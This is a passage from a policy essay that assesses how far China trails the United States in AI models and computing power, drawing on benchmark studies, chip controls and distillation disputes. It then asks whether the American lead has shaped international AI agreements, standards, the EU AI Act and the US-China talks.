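Another explanation for these cases is that arms agreements come when rivals are about equal, whoever has the better technology, because a country that is behind will not accept limits that keep it there and one far ahead sees little reason to limit itself. Maurer mentions critics who go further and think that negotiations only confirm the existing balance.

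Arms talks have often failed when one country was ahead and succeeded when rivals were closer to equal. Naval talks failed in 1912, when Britain was ahead, and nuclear talks failed in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's government proposed freezing both sides' missiles and bombers while the United States was well ahead, and the Soviet government refused. Britain and the United States agreed on equal fleets in 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union reached the 1972 agreements after the Soviet Union had caught up in the number of missiles.

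But spy satellites also improved between 1964 and 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit the satellites for the later success, because each side could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. The American lead was shrinking at the same time, so we can't separate the effects of parity and better monitoring by comparing these two negotiations.

Parity explains other agreements less well. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 in return for weaker American bases. Under the 1987 missile treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to spend less on weapons and had decided that inspections were not very dangerous. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to a New Books Network summary, that changes in a rival's domestic politics can make arms control possible. Germany accepted severe limits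 in 1919 because it had lost a war and could not refuse, and it then cheated on them.

Parity therefore seems to be helpful but not necessary. A country that is behind may still agree if it gets something else it wants, or if it expects to do worse by continuing to compete. This gives some support to Bessent's view that a lead can get a rival to negotiate, but less to the idea that the leader can then dictate the terms.

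Six cases can't establish how often a lead brings influence. They are famous partly because of how they ended, and they leave out technologies for which nobody called a conference, perhaps because the leader did as it pleased. The United States took part in all six, so they may reflect American diplomacy more than the behavior of leading countries in general. The cases also aren't independent, because negotiators learned from earlier attempts.

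These cases are better at ruling out simple claims. The Baruch Plan shows that a monopoly does not guarantee an agreement, and radio shows that a challenger can win one. But in every case the country behind could refuse bad terms because it could hope to catch up, or at least to manage without the leader. An intelligence explosion might remove that hope.

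## How close China is to the United States in AI

Whether China can realistically catch up depends on how far behind it is, and people who want different policies give very different answers. Bessent says China is "trailing substantially", in a clip from Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wants to sell China more chips, and 80,000 Hours quotes his warning that China is "nanoseconds behind". In most tests, Chinese models reach a given level of ability four to eight months after American ones. That is close enough to call China a near-peer in models, but the term is a poor description of its position in computing power, where it has far less than the United States.

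### Months behind on tests

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model's score and worked out how long ago an American model had first beaten it, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, which came out that April.

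In May 2026 Epoch AI similarly compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. From January to May, the best open models were four months behind on average, compared with three months in an earlier study covering 2023 to 2025. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed, so both comparisons involve many of the same companies.

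However, the estimated gap fell from seven months to four because Epoch AI changed its rule for deciding when one model had matched another, not because China had caught up by three months. Each score is uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. When they instead required the open model to have a higher score on the index itself, the gap was six months.

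For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), which put it about five months behind. But its score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, and 159 would have matched GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. The gap in months also depends on when someone measures it, because it grows daily until a new model comes out. By the end of May, Kimi K2.6 was six months behind.

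The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it.

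CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, but British testers reached a similar result. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also reported that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. But when AISI had models attack simulated company networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

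AISI warned that these results did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large jumps in cyber ability in April. American and British testers later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at exploiting software faults, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautioned that its cyber score for Kimi K3 came from a single set of 41 tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyber. The tests differ too much to tell whether the cyber gap has widened since July.

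In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, puts the American lead at six to nine months. He cites no source, but Chhabra gave the same range in July. The upper end is plausible if one counts models that American companies have built but not yet released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) adds about two months for such models, though that is the author's own estimate.

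Chinese developers have also said they are behind. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20 percent, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Tencent's chief AI scientist, however, thought China could catch up in that time.

### Large gaps on some tests and none on others

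An average also hides how much the gap varies between skills. These are some of the scores, in percent, that CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 and two American models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
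| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Exploiting faults in a browser's code (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The three models are nearly equal in mathematics because the test is too easy for all of them. An average of many easy tests will show a small gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (April 2026) says that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. That can be true while American models are almost three times as good at a harder task.

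PortBench is also private, so developers can't prepare their models for it. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests more broadly and finds that public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside companies that run open models badly. CAISI avoided this problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

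### Why months, points and computing power move differently

Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In early 2026 the best open models were about 8 points behind, or seven months at that rate. Models that do not reason step by step before answering have improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would be 16 months. If American progress speeds up, Chinese companies could therefore be fewer months behind without closing the gap in points, and the gap in points would grow if they stayed the same number of months behind.

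Each further step in AI ability takes several times as much computing power. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that the top American AI companies had about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, even counting what the rivals rented abroad. ChinaTalk reports that the institute expected this advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how ability has grown with computing power in the past. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. If the American advantage doubled to 32 times, the expected lead would grow only to about 16 months.

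Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven times, again without citing a source, and says it is still growing. He compares whole countries, whereas the Institute for Progress compared leading companies, which may explain some of the difference. But 80,000 Hours also compares countries and gives 16 times, so at least one of these estimates is probably wrong or loosely described. 80,000 Hours also says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, a figure that compares new chips.

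The choice of ratio affects how much Chinese progress needs explaining. A 16-fold advantage implies a 13-month lead, about twice what Epoch AI measured. The same conversion gives a lead of about nine months for a sevenfold advantage, only slightly more than Epoch AI's average.

### Distillation

The Institute for Progress thinks distillation explains why Epoch AI found a gap shorter than 13 months. It estimated that distillation lets Chinese companies recover about six and a half months, which helps them as much as having four times as many chips. Subtracting that from 13 months leaves roughly Epoch AI's figure. But the institute had little evidence, some of it from DeepSeek's experiments with training smaller models on R1's outputs.

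Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, doubts that distillation explains so much. He told a congressional committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers have published real innovations that American researchers recognize (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). For instance, DeepSeek found a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs. If Chan is right, stopping distillation would widen the gap by less than six months. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more chips can run more experiments, so American companies should find at least as many such improvements.

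Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, most of them by MiniMax, which wanted coding skills. In September it accused Alibaba of collecting 151 million in three months. The Chinese government has denied copying American models. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes a newer Chinese argument that does not depend on Anthropic's numbers being wrong, which is that banning distillation would be an unfair trade practice and proof that the United States wants to dominate technology.

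Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut what distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find ways around it. ChinaTalk points out that a customer can still see which files a model edits and which tests it runs, so Chinese companies can keep learning from its coding. Coding is the skill that would help most in building better AI.

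### Chip controls and published models

Chinese companies have found several ways around the chip controls that should widen the US lead. This year they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards that fall just under the export limits, according to 80,000 Hours. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips. Renting chips has been the largest source of computing power. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips there and bring it home.

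The Chinese government also limits what its companies can buy. When the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, Chinese officials told companies to hold off on buying the chips, to protect China's own chipmakers. The approval has therefore narrowed the gap less than critics feared, and Nvidia has gained less from it than it hoped.

The American rule of November 16, 2026, on data centers abroad could matter more because it targets renting. It hasn't affected any measurement of the gap yet, since companies trained the models now on sale before it existed. Past enforcement has had some effect. After the American government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

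Chan thinks the controls slow China now but may speed up its chip industry later. Chinese chips made up nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia alone held over 90 percent before 2023. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. They can still win customers in China without being nearly as good, because the American and Chinese governments both restrict Nvidia's sales there.

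Published models help both countries' companies. Z.ai has adopted a method that DeepSeek invented for saving computing power, but American companies can study it too. This makes it hard for a Chinese company that publishes its work to pull ahead with a new idea. Because anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as the time network defenders have to prepare.

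### Spreading a technology and inventing it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that comparing countries' most advanced AI misses what matters most for national power. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have risen by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, throughout their economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy because its factories made wider use of new machine tools. In the 1980s, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in memory chips and consumer electronics. Ding argues that Japan fell short because Americans used computers in more industries.

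Ding attributes these outcomes largely to ordinary engineers. A country needs many people who can adapt a new technology to a particular mine, bank or hospital, and it needs schools and professional bodies that teach them common methods. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them, so counts of its patents and top laboratories exaggerate its strength.

The Chinese government seems to share Ding's priorities. Its "AI Plus" program is meant to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, education and government, and Chan says officials care more about this than about building AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence. Chinese companies are also expanding their cloud services abroad, especially in poorer countries. About 70 percent of the adapted models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese model, according to Trivium China. The American company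 Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Chinese models appeal to users partly because they are cheaper. AISI calculated that one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Revenue doesn't count people who use free models, and download counts include models that someone tried once and deleted. Neither measure shows how much more each country's factories and offices produce because of AI, which one would need to know to test Ding's argument.

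Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests that both countries are ahead, in different tasks. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, he defines a country's lead as the set of tasks that a skilled user can do with its models but not with the other country's. American models can do some things that no Chinese model can. But a hospital that wants to run a strong model on its own computers, without needing the developer's permission, may find that only a Chinese model meets its needs, which would put China ahead for that use.

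Ding's argument weakens the claim that staying ahead in AI helps a country set the rules, if a country gets its power from using AI widely and others can copy a new model within months. But he studied changes that took decades, and he was explaining economic power, which is only one source of influence over rules. An intelligence explosion could also determine which country is stronger before either economy had adopted much AI.

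### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, and many people in Washington conclude that the United States should first lengthen its lead. In December 2026 Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, described asking some of them, "How far ahead is far ahead?" and getting no clear answer. She inferred from the policies they supported that they wanted the largest lead possible. Sullivan had set the same goal for chips in 2022.

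How much of their lead American companies would lose by slowing down depends partly on how Chinese companies would respond. Amodei assumed that Chinese companies would keep their present speed, but ChinaTalk points out that they would have less to copy. If American companies held each new model back for six extra months of testing, and copying gains China about six months, the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead, but perhaps less than people expect. If each doubling of computing power is worth about three months, American companies that gave up half of theirs would lose about three months.

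If American companies stopped improving their models, Chinese companies might pass them after seven months at their current speed, or after about 13 months without any of the gains they get from copying. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so even the longer estimate reaches only the low end of that range, and it depends on the Institute for Progress being right about distillation.

Qian thinks the main obstacle is psychological. She argues that many people in Washington are still reacting to the shock of DeepSeek's R1 and suspect that China has some advantage that tests don't measure, often mentioning its engineers, electricity and data. Qian replies that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use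 that power for AI. And because Chinese makes up only about 1 percent of text on the web, companies in both countries train their models mostly on the same Western material.

Her evidence about what people in Washington think comes mostly from conversations, so it can't show how common this fear is. But the fear would explain why repeated findings of a lead of several months have not made slowing down more acceptable. Officials may also have a simpler reason not to say how large a lead would be enough: they would be expected to slow down once the lead reached that size, and they would be blamed if the next Chinese model turned out better than anyone had predicted.

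## Who has set the international rules for AI since 2023

Since 2023, Britain, France, India, Spain and other countries have together proposed more international agreements on AI than the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, combined. The American lead has mattered more for technical formats that spread through the market, and within a group of countries that supply or buy chips. The United States stayed ahead in AI throughout this period, but its influence in talks among governments depended heavily on whether the president was willing to sign.

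### The main agreements

| Agreement | Date | Proposed by | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised that November | United States | 58 countries by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety | November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the European Union (EU) | Yes | Yes |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | United States | Consensus, with over 120 co-sponsors | Yes | Yes |
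| UN resolution on AI capacity-building | July 2024 | China | Consensus, with over 140 co-sponsors | Yes | Yes |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | Council of Europe | 10 signatories on the first day | Signed | No |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI | September 2024 | South Korea and co-hosts | 61 countries | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | France | About 60 | No | Yes |
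| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica led the talks | Consensus, then 117 votes to 2 for the panel's members | Voted against the members | Yes |
| A Coruña text on military AI | February 2026 | Spain | 35 countries | No | No |
| New Delhi summit declaration | February 2026 | India | 88 countries and organizations at first | Yes | Yes |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | July 2026 | China | 29 countries at first, 38 by November | No | Yes |
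| Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | United States | 10 countries | Yes | No |

The numbers of supporters represent different kinds of commitment. Governments that co-sponsor a UN General Assembly resolution are endorsing a non-binding text. The WAICO agreement is a treaty and, as with most treaties, governments that sign it still have to ratify it. The only other treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's.

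Seven of the twelve proposals came from neither the United States nor China. Britain could bring both to Bletchley in 2023 partly because it was not competing with either for the lead in AI. The governments there agreed that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to keep meeting, but they did not promise to restrict anything.

### American support under Biden and Trump

In March 2024, President Joe Biden's diplomats won consensus at the United Nations for a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among the co-sponsors. It covered only civilian uses and included help for poorer countries, which many governments wanted. In July, the United States joined the consensus on a Chinese resolution about helping poorer countries with AI. The Chinese resolution also favored an open and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats could cite this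 language against the American chip controls, but it did not oblige the United States to change them.

The United States faced a harder negotiation at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries. The EU wanted the Council's AI convention to cover private companies as well as governments. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted each country to decide how to treat companies, as did Britain, Canada and Japan. The United States signed the final text, which lets each country choose whether to apply the convention's duties to companies or deal with the risks in some other way.

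This is close to the evidence needed to show that leading in AI helps a country set the rules, because a contested rule moved toward the leader's position. A treaty without the United States would have left out most frontier developers, so the other negotiators had reason to make concessions to get its signature. But several American allies wanted the same thing, and the treaty does not bind the United States unless it ratifies it.

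The United States refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks after President Donald Trump took office. Britain also refused, saying the text was too vague about global governance and national security, but China signed. At the United Nations, governments agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. When the General Assembly approved the experts in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted no, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes. The panel still includes American researchers, who serve as individuals.

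The American lead also shrank in these years, which could support the influence claim. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models were about a year behind when the United States won its consensus in 2024, and several months behind when it lost the vote in 2026. But the United States was also asking for something quite different. In 2024 it offered other countries a resolution they could use, and in 2026 it asked them to reject a panel they had already agreed to create. Its allies had no obvious reason to vote differently because a Chinese model had improved.

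The New Delhi declaration also suggests that content mattered more than the size of the lead. Trump's officials signed it a year after refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi text was voluntary and focused on spreading the benefits of AI. India may have avoided stricter language to get the Americans to sign, but the Indian government also wanted investment and growth, so the text may simply reflect its own preferences.

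### Three summits on military AI

At the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a short call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a longer blueprint, but China did not. Neither country endorsed the text in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, which 35 of the 85 countries attending supported, down from 61 supporters in Seoul.

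China had stayed out of the Seoul text too, so its absence does not explain the fall. The American position had changed, and some allies may not have wanted to accept commitments that their most powerful partner had refused. But the 2026 text was also somewhat more specific, which could have deterred governments regardless of what the United States did.

A country that leads in AI can win wide support for its own text without winning over its rivals. American diplomats got 57 other governments to endorse the separate American declaration on military AI, but not China or Russia, the rivals whose armed forces worried them most. Supporters promise, among other things, to review new weapons for legality, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly.

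### WAICO and Pax Silica

In 2026 both governments turned to organizing their own groups. In July, a year after China proposed WAICO, 29 countries signed its founding agreement (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization that will promote cooperation and "beneficial, safe and fair" AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, and said the next day that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

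By November 9 WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Cao and Sun 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that day that China wanted to get the organization running and focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. So far WAICO is better evidence that China can recruit members than that it can write rules, though most of the more than 140 governments that co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution have not joined.

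Pax Silica is an American initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed its first declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined them in the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026. The ten governments promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that the industry needs. They also agreed to set up working groups, including one on AI adoption, and American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)).

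Pax Silica's membership reflects countries' places in the AI supply chain more than their skill at building models. Japan makes chipmaking materials and machines, and South Korea makes memory chips. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Qatar and the Emirates have money for data centers and want American chips to put in them. The United States can organize these countries because it designs the best AI chips, can license their export, and is a large market and a military ally of several members. Most of these conditions would remain even if Chinese models soon caught up with American ones.

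No country on the San Francisco Declaration is among WAICO's first 29 signatories, based on a list in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on Supercar Blondie, a website better known for cars. The split only loosely follows existing political groups. India and the Emirates belong to BRICS, where Xi has offered a shared AI platform, but they signed the declaration with the United States. Malaysia and Indonesia are listed as signing with China, although both import large numbers of American-designed chips, which joining WAICO has apparently not required them to give up.

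Each side says its group is open. The US State Department said Pax Silica was not meant to isolate any country, while a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the November declaration by criticizing closed and exclusive groupings. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. WAICO would have gained its most important missing member if the United States had accepted, and a refusal let China present the United States as uncooperative.

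### What a host can put into a text

Two recent meetings show how much a host can influence a meeting's text. In 2026, China chaired the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include the United States. Before the Shenzhen summit, Chinese officials wanted a declaration with practical results on AI and other subjects (EconoTimes, *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week*, 2026). In July, APEC ministers had already adopted a framework for regional cooperation on AI. Two days before the summit ended, the Chinese chair of the preparatory meetings said members had reached an important consensus on AI but gave no details (Stan, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China’s Chen Xu says*, 2026).

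The leaders' 23-point text was much thinner. On AI, they only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", such as its existing AI initiative (ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026)). APEC works by consensus, so the United States, like any other member, could keep regulation out without persuading anyone else. APEC has also struggled to agree on other subjects, and in 2018 its leaders issued no joint text.

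The United States held the G20 presidency in the same year. By July, it had narrowed the group's agenda, according to Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*. In early September, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Within days, the G20 agreed in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on principles for emerging technologies that favored faster innovation, investment and growth (IANS, 2026, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*). The leaders' summit in Miami was due in December.

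The American host therefore got a text closer to its wishes than the Chinese host did, but the two hosts wanted different things. When every member has to agree, it is easier to block a new institution than to create one, so a government that wants few rules starts with an advantage. A country far behind in AI would have this advantage too, although other members might care less about its objections.

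### Technical standards

Experts write most technical standards, with little involvement from diplomats. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly run the main international committee for AI standards. National standards bodies send experts to its working groups to draft and revise a document until the members are ready to vote. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

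The American standards body has run the committee's secretariat since the beginning, organizing the work and managing the documents. The first chair, Wael William Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei. The leaders of the early working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China. Companies anywhere can choose to follow the committee's 2023 standard on how an organization should manage its AI systems.

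China has more room for influence in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that also oversees the radio rules. Governments have more power there, and developing countries that cannot afford to write their own standards often use the ITU's. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

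The ITU has also turned down important Chinese proposals. In 2019 Huawei and its partners proposed a redesign of basic internet technology, called "New IP", and asked the ITU to develop it. European and American opponents argued that it would duplicate the work of existing engineering bodies and could give governments more control over users. By the end of 2020 the ITU's members had declined to pursue it, although related ideas returned under other names.

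Researchers can count Chinese proposals and committee chairs more easily than they can tell whose ideas survive in a finished standard. Chinese experts have taken on many more ISO secretariats than they had in 2010, though Germany and the United States still had more in the early 2020s. Such counts are fairly good evidence that China is participating, but weak evidence that it is getting its way, because a chair is supposed to be neutral and a company can submit many documents that the committee merges, rewrites or drops. Chinese local governments have also paid companies to take part in standards work, so a rise in proposals may partly reflect the subsidies.

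The American lead had a more visible effect outside these committees. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting an AI model to outside files and programs. Within about six months, OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu had adopted it without any government vote. Many Chinese developers also let customers send requests to their models in the format OpenAI uses, to make switching easy.

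These formats are good evidence that companies near the frontier can set a standard by market adoption, but they also show how limited that influence can be. Developers gained from sharing a format and had little reason to care whose it was. Anthropic's protocol does not determine which models are safe to release, and it has not stopped Alibaba from competing with Anthropic. Anthropic later handed the protocol to an industry foundation, so the company no longer controls it alone.

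### The European Union's AI Act

No EU developer matches the best American companies, but the EU has written the most far-reaching binding rules for AI in any large market outside China. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies to companies from any country that offer AI in the EU. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it for serious dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A company that breaks the rules on general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

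In 2025 the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting these duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the law and may have to explain to regulators how it does so by other means.

Anu Bradford's account of how European rules spread fits some of the EU AI Act's duties better than others. A developer usually trains a large model once and sells it in many countries, so if European law leads it to test the model more carefully, customers elsewhere also get the better-tested model. A rule about how a French employer may use AI to choose job applicants has less effect abroad, because the supplier can offer different settings in France. Companies can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024.

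The EU later delayed many of the Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Trump's officials had pressed it to loosen its rules, but European companies had also complained, and the technical standards needed to apply the law were late. American pressure may have contributed to the delay, but it is hard to say how much, or whether that influence came from America's strength in AI or from Europe's dependence on the United States for trade and defense.

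The EU's AI Act is still evidence against the idea that only the leading country writes the rules. The EU's influence comes from its market of about 450 million consumers and from regulators who can impose fines. But American developers are subject to that influence only while they want European customers, and the Act does not cover Chinese or American military laboratories because it exempts military uses.

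### The talks between the two governments

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That month an American diplomat publicly asked China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had already done. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control of that decision, and both governments published the agreement.

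Here the Chinese government accepted an American request on an important subject. It probably gave up very little, since no government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision, and the promise came without inspections. The American lead in AI may not have mattered much, since Britain and France, which also have nuclear weapons, had made the same promise without a comparable lead.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They discussed AI again during trade talks that September (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). In those talks, the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue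 and incident channel* (2026).

The U.S. and Chinese governments each published their own version of what Trump and Xi then agreed in Washington, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans said the next exchange would take place "by November", and the Chinese said "in November". Both versions included a channel for reporting incidents, and neither limited the development or use of AI.

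The White House also claimed that both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The disagreement was small, but the ministry kept using "artificial intelligence" instead of the American term.

The governments left most of the incident channel's design for later. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold, and each would need technical staff to handle the messages. He suggested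 that one trigger should be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan's proposed trigger was serious physical or economic harm, such as from an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

An incident channel is easier to accept than an inspection because each government decides what to disclose, but that also makes it easier to hide incidents. A government whose AI agent has broken into a foreign network may not want to admit it, particularly if its spies were using the same method. In mid-November the channel was not yet operating, according to people who spoke to Reuters, and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials.

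After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described the understanding on human involvement in military decisions in several ways in the same interview. He said that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, The Straits Times reported. The second version is much narrower, because a commander could approve an operation at the start and let machines choose every target afterward. Because there is no written text, nobody outside the talks can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he thought he was making a commitment at all.

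Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that precise wording also matters because officers with little time in a war may simply approve what a machine recommends. A person would then be involved in every decision without having much control over it.

The bilateral record does not clearly show who set the agenda. The United States proposed the alert system and got agreement on a channel without lifting its chip controls, which gives some support to Bessent's view that the American lead makes China willing to negotiate. But the September summit also produced lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)), so either side could have traded a concession on one subject for a gain on another.

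Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve. He told a panel that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. His view fits the near-peer claim about governance, but the Geneva meeting achieved less than the 2026 talks, even though it took place when the gap was at its widest. Much else had changed by 2026, including the presidents' interests, and AI agents had broken into real computer systems in a series of incidents.

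### Whether American absence gives ground to China

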